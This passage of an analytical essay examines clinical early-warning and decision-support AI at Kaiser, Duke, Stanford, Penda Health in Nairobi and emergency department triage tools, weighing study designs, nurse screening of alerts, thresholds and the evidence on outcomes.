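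On its launch date, each hospital gained hourly predictions, remote nurses who read records at night, rapid response nurses with no other patients, new procedures for rescue and palliative care, and staff newly trained in all of them. Any of these might lower mortality. A rapid response nurse with time to walk the wards, for example, could notice that Rosa looks unwell without help from a model.

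Escobar and colleagues looked for changes in care that could explain the result. They found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, what treatments they gave or what patients decided about resuscitation, but fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care. The researchers could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause.

*Alert Driven Rescue* (Linnen, 2018) compared sepsis patients who survived after an alert at Kaiser hospitals with similar patients who died. Those who died had received more than twice as much intravenous fluid after the alert, while more of the survivors had received additional antibiotics, often before it. Doctors probably gave more fluid to patients who were already doing badly, so the comparison can't show that fluid was harmful or which response to an alert saves lives. Escobar and colleagues also cite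 a smaller but more rigorous trial, led by Kollef, which randomised patients to have their alerts displayed to clinicians or withheld. Displaying the alerts shortened hospital stays but did not change mortality.

Kaiser could have learned more from its expansion by giving each hospital the extra nurses some months before switching on the alerts, because any fall in deaths during those months could not have come from the model. To test the nurse screen, Kaiser would also have needed hospitals where the same alerts went straight to bedside staff. The pilot hospitals did show scores to clinicians, but they also calculated and displayed those scores differently from the other hospitals, and the researchers didn't compare the two designs.

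### Alerts that the remote nurse dismisses

Accounts differ on whether the remote nurse can decide not to call the hospital about an alert. Escobar and colleagues and Paulson and colleagues describe a nurse who reviews the record and contacts the hospital, which suggests that every alert leads to a call. AHRQ and Kaiser's press release describe a nurse who decides whether a call is needed. The practice may have changed over time, or the research articles may have described only the usual case.

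If the nurse can dismiss alerts, the value of screening depends on which ones the nurse dismisses. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are for patients who will deteriorate, and the nurse dismisses 40 false alerts and 2 true ones. Bedside staff then receive 58 alerts, of which 18 are true, so the positive predictive value rises from 20% to 31%. Screening has removed 20 false alerts for each true one. If the ward will accept 11.5 false alerts to catch one deteriorating patient, as the 8% threshold implies, screening is worthwhile. If the nurse had dismissed 6 true alerts with the 40 false ones, the ratio would be less than 7 to 1, and the ward would have been better off without screening.

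Neither Escobar and colleagues' article nor AHRQ's summary reports how many alerts the remote nurses dismissed or what happened to those patients. If Kaiser's compliance rate covers all alerts, at least nine in ten led to a note by a rapid response nurse within three hours, so the remote nurses dismissed at most one in ten. But the rate may cover only the alerts they passed on, in which case it gives no information about the ones they dismissed.

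The mortality results include patients whose alerts were dismissed, because the researchers placed every patient who reached the threshold at an active hospital in the intervention group. The programme may therefore have helped overall even if some dismissals were wrong. A hospital that wanted to reduce wrong dismissals would have to review individual cases, because an average cannot show which dismissals were wrong.

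The remote nurses check whether each hospital's rapid response nurse and doctor did what the protocol requires. AHRQ describes no similar check on the remote nurses, but the oversight committee could ask a doctor to review a random sample of dismissed alerts each month, along with every dismissed alert where the patient died or went to intensive care within the next 12 hours. The random sample would show how the nurses usually decide, while the deaths and intensive care transfers would be more likely to include serious mistakes.

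When the remote nurse passes on an alert, bedside clinicians can learn of it because the rapid response nurse speaks to the team and writes a note. The published accounts mention no notice to the ward when the remote nurse dismisses an alert. This could matter for Rosa if the remote nurse reads that she is in pain, attributes her fast pulse to that and decides not to call, while the nurse at her bedside has noticed that she has become confused but has not yet written it down. Neither nurse would know what the other knew, and either sign alone is easy to explain away.

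One remedy would be to record each dismissed alert in the patient's chart, with the reason, but without sending anyone a message. A bedside nurse who was already worried could then find it. Others might take the entry as reassurance that someone had checked the patient, so the entry would need to include a note that the remote nurse had only read the record.

### The nurses' protest of 2024

On 22 April 2024, members of the California Nurses Association, which represents 24,000 Kaiser nurses, protested outside Kaiser's medical center in San Francisco. KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024) put the crowd at about 200. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, one of the union's presidents and a nurse at a Kaiser family medicine clinic, said nurses had reported that the Advance Alert Monitor raised inaccurate alarms and failed to detect some patients' rapid decline. The nurses wanted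 health care organisations to pause the rollout of new AI tools.

Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously, that its physicians and care teams are always at the centre of decisions, and that "AI does not replace human assessment". It also said the monitor saves about 500 lives a year.

The published figures partly support both of the nurses' complaints about accuracy. A patient at the 8% threshold has a 92% chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours, and at that setting the model misses about half of all deteriorations. These errors do not show that patients would be safer without the system. Ward staff can still notice a deterioration themselves, and the system would do harm if they stopped looking because no alert had arrived. The mortality results for patients without alerts show no sign of that up to early 2019.

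Kaiser's reply does not address the union's other demand. In National Nurses United's *California Nurses Association demand patient safeguards against artificial intelligence technology* (2024), Gutierrez Vo asks that workers and unions take part in every step of development and be "empowered to decide whether and how AI is deployed". Kaiser did involve nurses in designing the programme, and its own nurses do the screening. Vincent Emeziem, an intensive care nurse on the programme's team at Kaiser's Antioch hospital, said in a Kaiser publication that many patients had benefited. But an employer that appoints nurses to a planning team still makes the final decision, and the union wanted a share in it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *California nurses protest ‘untested’ AI as it proliferates in health care* (2024) points out that outsiders cannot easily judge how well Kaiser had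 listened before the protest. The dispute has since widened. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026) reports complaints from telephone advice nurses about workplace surveillance, ahead of contract talks.

### Duke's nurses and the emergency doctors

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses also screen a model's alerts before doctors see them, but these nurses have had to win over doctors in another department. The hospital's system, Sepsis Watch, covers the emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital brought the system into use after a team of clinicians, statisticians and engineers began work in 2016.

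The model is a neural network that predicts whether a patient will meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, its developers built it using data from 42,000 inpatient encounters, and it updates its predictions every hour. The results appear in a web application. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, rapid response nurses began reviewing them on 5 November 2018. When a patient looked at risk, the nurse telephoned the patient's emergency doctor.

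Some of these nurses came from the cardiac intensive care unit. They were calling doctors in another department about patients those doctors were already treating, based on a prediction that neither the nurses nor the doctors could explain. The WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, said that when a doctor asked why the system had picked out a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

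Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, studied how the nurses dealt with this. They use "repair" to mean mending the working relationships and habits that a new system disrupts. Sepsis Watch had changed who told whom about a sick patient, and the nurses had to make the new arrangement acceptable. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk based on the study, describes how the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. A doctor who gets a warning while resuscitating someone may forget it, and a nurse who knows the department can choose a better moment. The model's accuracy figures don't measure this skill, so a hospital that bought the same software but lacked such nurses could get worse results.

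At Kaiser, a rapid response nurse assesses the patient before contacting the doctor, which probably makes the conversation easier. The nurse can say that Rosa is confused and her blood pressure is falling, and the doctor can act on those findings without trusting the score. A Duke nurse calling from another unit worked from the record and the prediction.

The evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care is weaker than the evidence for Kaiser's system. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during the six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. It says the system improved compliance with treatment standards. However, it also says its percentages, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, date from before the launch, so they do not show an improvement.

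Duke has also kept a nurse between the alerts and bedside staff in a newer system, which predicts general deterioration within 12 hours. Duke had previously tried an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, a standard points system based mainly on vital signs, which alerted frontline nurses directly. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, it did not effectively reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and it caused serious alarm fatigue. The new system went live at Duke University Hospital in May 2025, on units for patients who need closer monitoring than an ordinary ward provides. It pages the charge nurse of a patient response team about 8.7 times a day. By mid-April 2026 it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay.

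With help from the nurses who receive these pages, Duke lengthened the pause after each page from four hours to six and stopped alerts for patients on comfort care. At Duke Regional Hospital, the developers plan to set the thresholds partly by how many patients the response nurses can see. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, a nurse who gets a page reads the record and then briefly examines the patient. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team. If there is a lesser concern, the nurse tells the bedside nurse and the doctor on call. The nurse also writes a note and adds the patient to a list for further visits over the next 24 hours. The published accounts of Kaiser's system do not describe this kind of record for dismissed alerts. Duke has not yet published results on deaths or transfers.

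### Alerts that go straight to the ward

Other hospitals send alerts to the treating team without having a nurse screen them first. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes such a system at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 on the Epic Deterioration Index automatically alerts the patient's nurse and doctor at the same time. They then hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist. Neither can dismiss the alert without the other knowing.

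| System | Who sees the alert first | How the treating team hears |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurse | Through the hospital's rapid response nurse |
| Duke, Sepsis Watch | Rapid response nurse | By telephone |
| Duke Raleigh, deterioration model | Rounding nurse | From that nurse, after a bedside assessment |
| Stanford, Epic Deterioration Index | The patient's nurse and doctor | Directly |
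| St. Michael's, CHARTwatch | The team's doctor and the charge nurse | Directly |

Stanford chose its threshold from a validation study in which sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%, so the model missed four in five deteriorations, and 80% of its alerts were false. Kaiser's threshold has a sensitivity of 49%. The comparison is rough because the two models predict different outcomes over different periods, but it fits the idea that a hospital where nurses screen alerts first can tolerate a more sensitive setting.

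The strongest recent evidence that an early warning system can save lives comes from a trial published in 2025 and summarised by NEJM Journal Watch. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use a new system or continue without it. The software based its predictions on nurses' documentation, which it analysed as they entered it. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on the units with the system and 0.95% on the others, a difference of 4 deaths per 1,000 patients. Kaiser estimated a difference of 3 per 1,000 for its own system, but it counted deaths over a longer period and did not use random assignment.

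The trial compared an early warning system with usual care, so it does not show whether a remote nurse should see the alerts first. A direct comparison would send the same model's alerts, at the same threshold, to bedside staff on some units and to a screening nurse on others. Both groups would also need the same number of rapid response nurses, or the extra staff could again account for the result.

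## A language model that decides when to interrupt: Penda Health in Nairobi

At Kaiser and Duke, a nurse reads each alert and judges whether it is worth a colleague's time. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, leaves that judgement to software. During a visit, its tool AI Consult sends the clinician's notes to a large language model, which returns a green, yellow or red rating. Only a red rating forces the clinician to look at it. AI Consult grades the possible mistakes in one patient's care, which affects the ones the clinician pays attention to. It does not rank patients against each other.

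Penda's 16 clinics together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Clinical officers treat people of all ages and often have no senior colleague to consult. According to OpenAI, Penda built the tool itself. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### From the notes to a colour

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The electronic record has separate boxes for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one and moves on, the system sends the model everything written so far, along with Penda's instructions. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. A visit produces seven or eight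 responses.

In one example, a 17-month-old had watery diarrhoea but was not dehydrated, and a stool test found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites. The model returned red because nothing in the notes justified metronidazole, and the clinician removed it.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
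|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the message |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up window | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or leave it as it is, and needs no approval for either. If the clinician changes something, the model checks the notes again.

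Penda arrived at this design after several others had failed. The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda made the next version run automatically. The developers tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. They added the yellow bell because with red windows alone they could not raise lesser problems without interrupting. They added the green tick later, after they noticed clinicians waiting in case an alert was coming.

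### Severity rules written in words

Penda defines its alert threshold in written instructions to the model, rather than as a number like St. Michael's, Kaiser and the hospitals using Epic's model. The instructions define each category and give sample cases for each colour. Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specifications, and tested and revised the tool with the IT staff. Clinicians commented on it in surveys and round-table discussions.

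In its revisions, the team made the model return red when vital signs were missing, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Early drafts also returned red for gaps in the patient's history. The team did not think these requests for more history unreasonable, but meeting them all would have changed too much about how Penda's clinicians write notes, so it relaxed the rule. It also stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics do not offer.

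Korom and colleagues describe red alerts as cases with a high probability or severity of harm. Probability and severity are roughly the *p* and *b* of the threshold rule given earlier, but the model returns no probability and the instructions assign no weight to a false alert. Readers therefore cannot calculate how many false alerts Penda would accept to catch one error, as they can from Kaiser's 8%. But Penda has published its full instructions, so a doctor who disagrees with a rule can propose different wording, though they cannot tell from the rule exactly how the model will apply it.

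Red alerts are common. At the start of the 2025 study, the tool showed red on its first check of at least one category in 45% of visits by clinicians who had it. Alerts at that rate would be too disruptive on a hospital ward, but they are less disruptive at Penda because the clinician is already at the screen and with the patient.

### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For the second group it ran as a silent trial, which the developers call "shadow mode". Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. (These add up to 39,579, although the article's summary gives 39,849.)

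A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing that the study involved AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

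In absolute terms, that is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Together, these figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. But when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only "fair", with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

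The physicians rated what clinicians wrote, and the study found no clear effect on how patients fared. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour is also a doubtful guide to the quality of care, since those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the treatment they expected.

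The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If all 1,000 daily visits grew by 3.4 minutes, Penda would need about 57 more clinician hours a day, or its patients would wait longer.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians on the panel. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and according to TIME, one of them, Karan Singhal, led the study. The raters did not know which group they were scoring, which limited how much they could have biased the scores. The researchers published their analysis code but withheld the patient data for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

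### Access to the tool and the push to use it

Those results come from the second part of the rollout. In the first month, clinicians had the tool and some initial training, but the tool made much less difference to their diagnoses and treatments.

| Reduction in errors | 30 January to 28 February | 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
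| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Penda's managers closely followed the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. At first the rate was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not, so the alerts were hardly changing what clinicians did.

In March Penda began a campaign. A respected colleague at each clinic coached the others, and managers presented real cases in which a red had improved care. Managers also asked clinicians to write their notes while the patient was still in the room, and told each clinician with the tool their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with colleagues' rates. By the end of the study, the rate was about 20% among clinicians with the tool and still 40% among the rest.

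The headline figures therefore compare the tool plus a campaign with neither. Korom and colleagues credit the campaign with much of the improvement after February. That is plausible, but other things changed too. During the first month engineers sped up a slow system, and red alerts had not always been visible. The team was still rewriting the instructions, and clinicians were getting used to the tool. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. To isolate the campaign's effect, Penda would have had to give everyone in the AI group the finished tool and coach only a random half of them.

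### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the trial, which the Gates Foundation funded. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda. The researchers added no incentives to use AI Consult, so this trial comes closer than the first study did to measuring the effect of access alone.

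Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect.

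The adjustment reverses the direction, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

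The trial supports the first study's findings about the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) bases its headline on these ratings. More specific measures changed less. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, or the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04 per patient to run.

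The trial may understate how much AI Consult helps clinicians who have never used it. If the trial randomly assigned clinicians without regard to their group in the earlier study, about half of those now working without the tool had already used it for up to 11 weeks and could apply what they had learned.

Its summary calls the tool safe, but the article adds that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) covers the older, on-request version. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of these, the advice reached the final notes. Penda's own audit of 100 early cases had found no actively harmful advice. At 7.8%, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some, so probably either the reviewers applied different standards or the tool changed between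 the two reviews.

### Errors that stay green

Korom and colleagues checked the colours against the physicians' ratings. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour the model gave in that category. It includes visits where the clinician could not see the colour.

| Last colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
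| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours ranked visits correctly by errors in diagnosis and treatment, but had no clear relation to errors in the choice of tests. Even so, a third of the visits that ended green on treatment contained an error by the panel's standard, and a clinician with the tool would have seen only a tick. In the later trial, experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They did not review a matching sample of greens, so that result does not measure missed errors.

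Penda's incident reports from the 2025 study include three cases in the AI group where the tool failed to suggest a safer course: a misdiagnosed stomach ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. In another case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the model had correctly returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first month, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

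Clinicians can leave yellow messages unopened under the rules Korom and colleagues describe, but a yellow alert can matter as much as a red one. In an NPR story that Michigan Public (2026) also carried, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes an infant who seemed to have a cold. A yellow box appeared with a message to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert, the child "would have just gone home."

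Showing more red alerts would catch some of these cases but would also interrupt more visits unnecessarily. Penda could instead ask doctors each month to read a random sample of visits that ended green or yellow, and rewrite the rules for the kinds of error they find. The doctors would still miss anything the clinician never wrote down.

### Disagreeing with a red

The clinician makes the final decision, but the left-in-red rate counts every disagreement as a failure. One clinician complained of getting reds for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. A clinician who sensibly kept to that plan would have fallen in the rankings. Such cases may not be rare, since the panel found no meaningful diagnostic error in 54% of visits where the last response on diagnosis was red.

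The trial's experts judged the clinicians more harshly. Of 1,000 red alerts, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the response unjustified in 716, so in at least 484 of those, clinicians had followed at least some of the advice. This supports Penda's worry that clinicians did too little about good alerts. A fairer measure would let clinicians give a short reason for leaving an alert red, and count against them only the reasons that a reviewer rejects.

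Clinicians with the tool also learned to avoid reds. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned better practice from the tool. The physicians who did the ratings found fewer wrong prescriptions in the AI group, which supports this interpretation.

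However, a clinician can avoid a red by changing the care or by changing the note. A clinician who has learned that the model flags a feverish child's note if it doesn't mention neck stiffness might examine the neck, or might just type that it was normal. The physicians on the panel saw only the record, so they couldn't tell which had happened. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 19% to 22% when OpenAI's models rated the same kind of records, compared with 13% when the physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Sending trained actors to the clinics as patients would show whether the examinations had improved along with the notes.

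### When the supplier changes the model

Penda controls the instructions, but OpenAI controls the model that applies them. Penda uses GPT-4o over the internet under a commercial licence and cannot inspect its inner workings. The developers designed AI Consult so they could replace the model with a better or cheaper one. They chose GPT-4o for its speed, since an answer is of little use after the clinician has moved on.

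This flexibility also means that the severity rules can change in practice when the model is replaced. A new model might apply the same instructions differently, so a note that was once rated red could be rated yellow. Penda might not notice the change, whereas a hospital that raises the threshold on Epic's sepsis model knows it has done so. If 3% of visits shifted from red to yellow, then at 1,000 visits a day, clinicians would no longer have to look at the warnings for about 30 patients a day.

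There is some doubt about which model the trial tested. Agweyu and colleagues say they used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled the first patients in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the stated version is wrong. They describe their results as a benchmark at one point in time, because performance depends on the model version.

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, and the ethics committees approved the research, not later updates to the model. Penda is therefore mainly responsible for checking a new model. It could use a method it already has, running the new model in shadow mode beside the old one for a few weeks and having clinicians read the visits where the colours differ before anyone relies on the new model. This works only while the old model is available, and OpenAI decides how long that is.

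## AI urgency levels at first contact: emergency departments and NHS general practice

Penda's AI Consult checks the work of a clinician who is already treating the patient. Other tools are used earlier, when someone arrives at an emergency department or sends an online request to a general practice, and nobody has yet decided how long that person can wait. A nurse assesses every arrival at the emergency department, with or without software, but at the general practice software may set the urgency before any clinician reads the request.

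### Five levels and a proposed one

American emergency departments most often use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to triage patients. Its levels run from 1, for an immediate threat to life, to 5, for a minor injury or illness (*Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*). Levels 1 and 2 are for patients in danger. The choice between levels 3, 4 and 5 depends on how much of the department's resources, such as scans and blood tests, the nurse expects the patient to use (ACEP Now, 2023). The scale leaves a lot to intuition, so two nurses can give the same patient different levels. A nurse who first thinks a patient looks stable may also stick to that impression and choose a level that is not urgent enough.

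In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues explain that patients at levels 1 and 2 have priority for immediate evaluation. Those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where staff can treat them quickly without a bed. Patients at level 3 usually take the ordinary route through the department and can wait longer than people who are less ill.

The same article describes a tool that proposes an urgency level from what staff routinely record on arrival: age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, current medical problems and how the patient got there. The tool estimates three risks: death in hospital or admission to intensive care, emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission to hospital for any reason. If either of the first two risks passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. For everyone else, it recommends level 3, 4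 or 5 according to the risk of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the proposed level with a short explanation in ordinary language, then assigns that level or a different one.

For example, Amina, 74 and short of breath, and Joe, 29 with chest pain since lifting weights, might arrive within a minute of each other. A nurse might put both at level 3, while the tool might propose level 2 for Amina and level 4 for Joe. If the nurse accepts both proposals, Amina gets a doctor's attention at once, Joe goes to the fast track, and both probably wait less than they would have at level 3.

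The developers had chosen the three outcomes beforehand, and someone had set the thresholds that turn a risk into a level. These choices change what the lower levels mean. An ordinary level 4 means that the patient will probably need few resources, whereas the tool's level 4 means that doctors are unlikely to admit the patient. The model learned from past admissions, so it partly reproduces doctors' earlier decisions about whom to admit, as CHARTwatch does with transfers in Toronto.

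### Before and after at three departments

Taylor and colleagues studied the tool at three emergency departments of one health system in the north-eastern United States, in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025). The departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it, a total of 174,648 visits. Levin and colleagues, who reused the data, give the numbers at each level. (The figures for levels 1 and 2 come from subtraction.)

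| ESI level | 180 days before | 180 days after |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses also became better at recognising patients who would later die in hospital or go to intensive care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length. High-acuity patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner. The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

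The study had no comparison hospitals, so it is hard to know how much of this the tool caused. Comparing one half-year with the next means comparing different seasons, and Taylor and colleagues accept that seasonal trends could distort their results. The first launch also came in the middle of the pandemic.

After the launches, the number of visits at level 3 fell by almost 4,500 from 40,701, even though the departments had about 9% more visits overall. The most likely explanation is that nurses sent several thousand people to the fast track whom they would previously have placed at level 3. The extra visits could have changed the mix of levels without any change in how nurses judged patients, but they would not have reduced the number at level 3. If all 7,840 had been for minor complaints, levels 4 and 5 would have risen to 30% of visits, and levels 1 and 2 would have fallen to 25%, their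 actual share after the launches.

This may have been right for nearly all of them. But a patient who should have stayed at level 3 gets a short visit and no bed. The study did not establish whether the new triage improved or harmed patients' later health.

Hospitals have a financial reason to like the change. Levin and colleagues report that revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods because the departments handled more visits without extra staff or space. This added $12.6 million to the operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same amount. Both estimates hold only if the tool made room for the extra visits. Four of the article's eight authors work for Danaher, whose group sells the tool, or its subsidiary Radiometer. A manager who wants to see more patients and a vendor who advertises faster care could both prefer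 a threshold that sends more people to the fast track, so the nurses should at least know what the threshold is and who chose it.

### When the nurse and the tool disagree

The software prompted nurses to say whether they agreed with the proposed level. Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who usually agreed generally performed better than the AI would have alone, while those who often disagreed always performed worse than the AI.

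It would be easy to conclude that nurses do better when they listen to the tool. Taylor and colleagues warn that the first group may simply have been better nurses, and a small calculation shows how. Let the tool be right about whether a patient is high-risk 80% of the time, and let two nurses work without ever looking at it. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the tool's. A nurse agrees with the tool when both are right or both are wrong:

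better nurse: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

weaker nurse: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

Of two nurses who have not read the AI's advice, the better one looks more willing to follow it. To measure the advice's effect, a hospital could have nurses record an urgency level first, then show the AI's proposed level to a random half of them.

A nurse who accepted every proposal would perform exactly as well as the AI. The nurses in the first group usually agreed with the AI but did better than it, so their advantage must have come from the cases where they overrode it. A hospital that forbade overrides would lose those corrections, although it would also prevent the errors of the nurses who overrode the AI often and badly.

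One compromise would let any nurse raise a patient above the proposed level without explanation, but require a nurse who wanted to go below it to ask a colleague to look at the patient too. This would put more patients in the top levels on a busy night. It might also add to automation bias, if some nurses accept a level they doubt because a second opinion takes time.

Human judgement does not always improve a model's predictions. Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses in several emergency departments to predict which patients the hospital would admit. According to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the nurses were right for 81.6% of patients and a machine learning model for 85.4%. The model identified 70.8% of the patients who were admitted, compared with 64.8% for the nurses. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the results.

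But forecasting admission is a narrower task than triage. The Danish ethnography *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* followed nurses and doctors in three departments and describes triage as something staff negotiate and revise, rather than a single act of classification. A nurse may move Amina up because her lips have turned blue since she sat down. The tool's proposal doesn't reflect this change because it uses data from her arrival.

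### What the pooled studies can and cannot tell

Taylor's departments used one tool in one health system. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and other digital triage. They could combine the results of only four, all on models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adults at emergency departments. The pooled AUC was 0.874, so such a model ranks a patient who will become critically ill above one who will not about 87% of the time.

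In all four studies, the AI had a higher AUC than conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120. The studies varied a great deal, and Ashour and colleagues expect that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.92. They rated only one of the 14 prediction studies in the review as having a low risk of bias. Hinson and colleagues tested AI triage in several working departments, using a before-and-after design like Taylor's. The reviewers rated that study at serious risk of bias, mainly because other things may have changed over the same period.

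Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested this kind of ranking in 2024 by having a language model read notes and pick the more urgent of two patients. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, reports that the model did as well as a physician. The researchers judged its answers against the ESI levels that nurses had assigned on arrival. If a nurse had rated a patient's urgency too low, a model that made the same mistake would have been marked correct.

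A high AUC shows that a model puts patients in a good order, but a department also has to decide how far down that order the top levels should reach. Ashour and colleagues therefore estimated what AI triage might do to 10,000 emergency visits, using studies that reported results at a definite threshold. The number of critically ill patients whom triage misses is

missed = (1 − sensitivity) × share who are critically ill × 10,000

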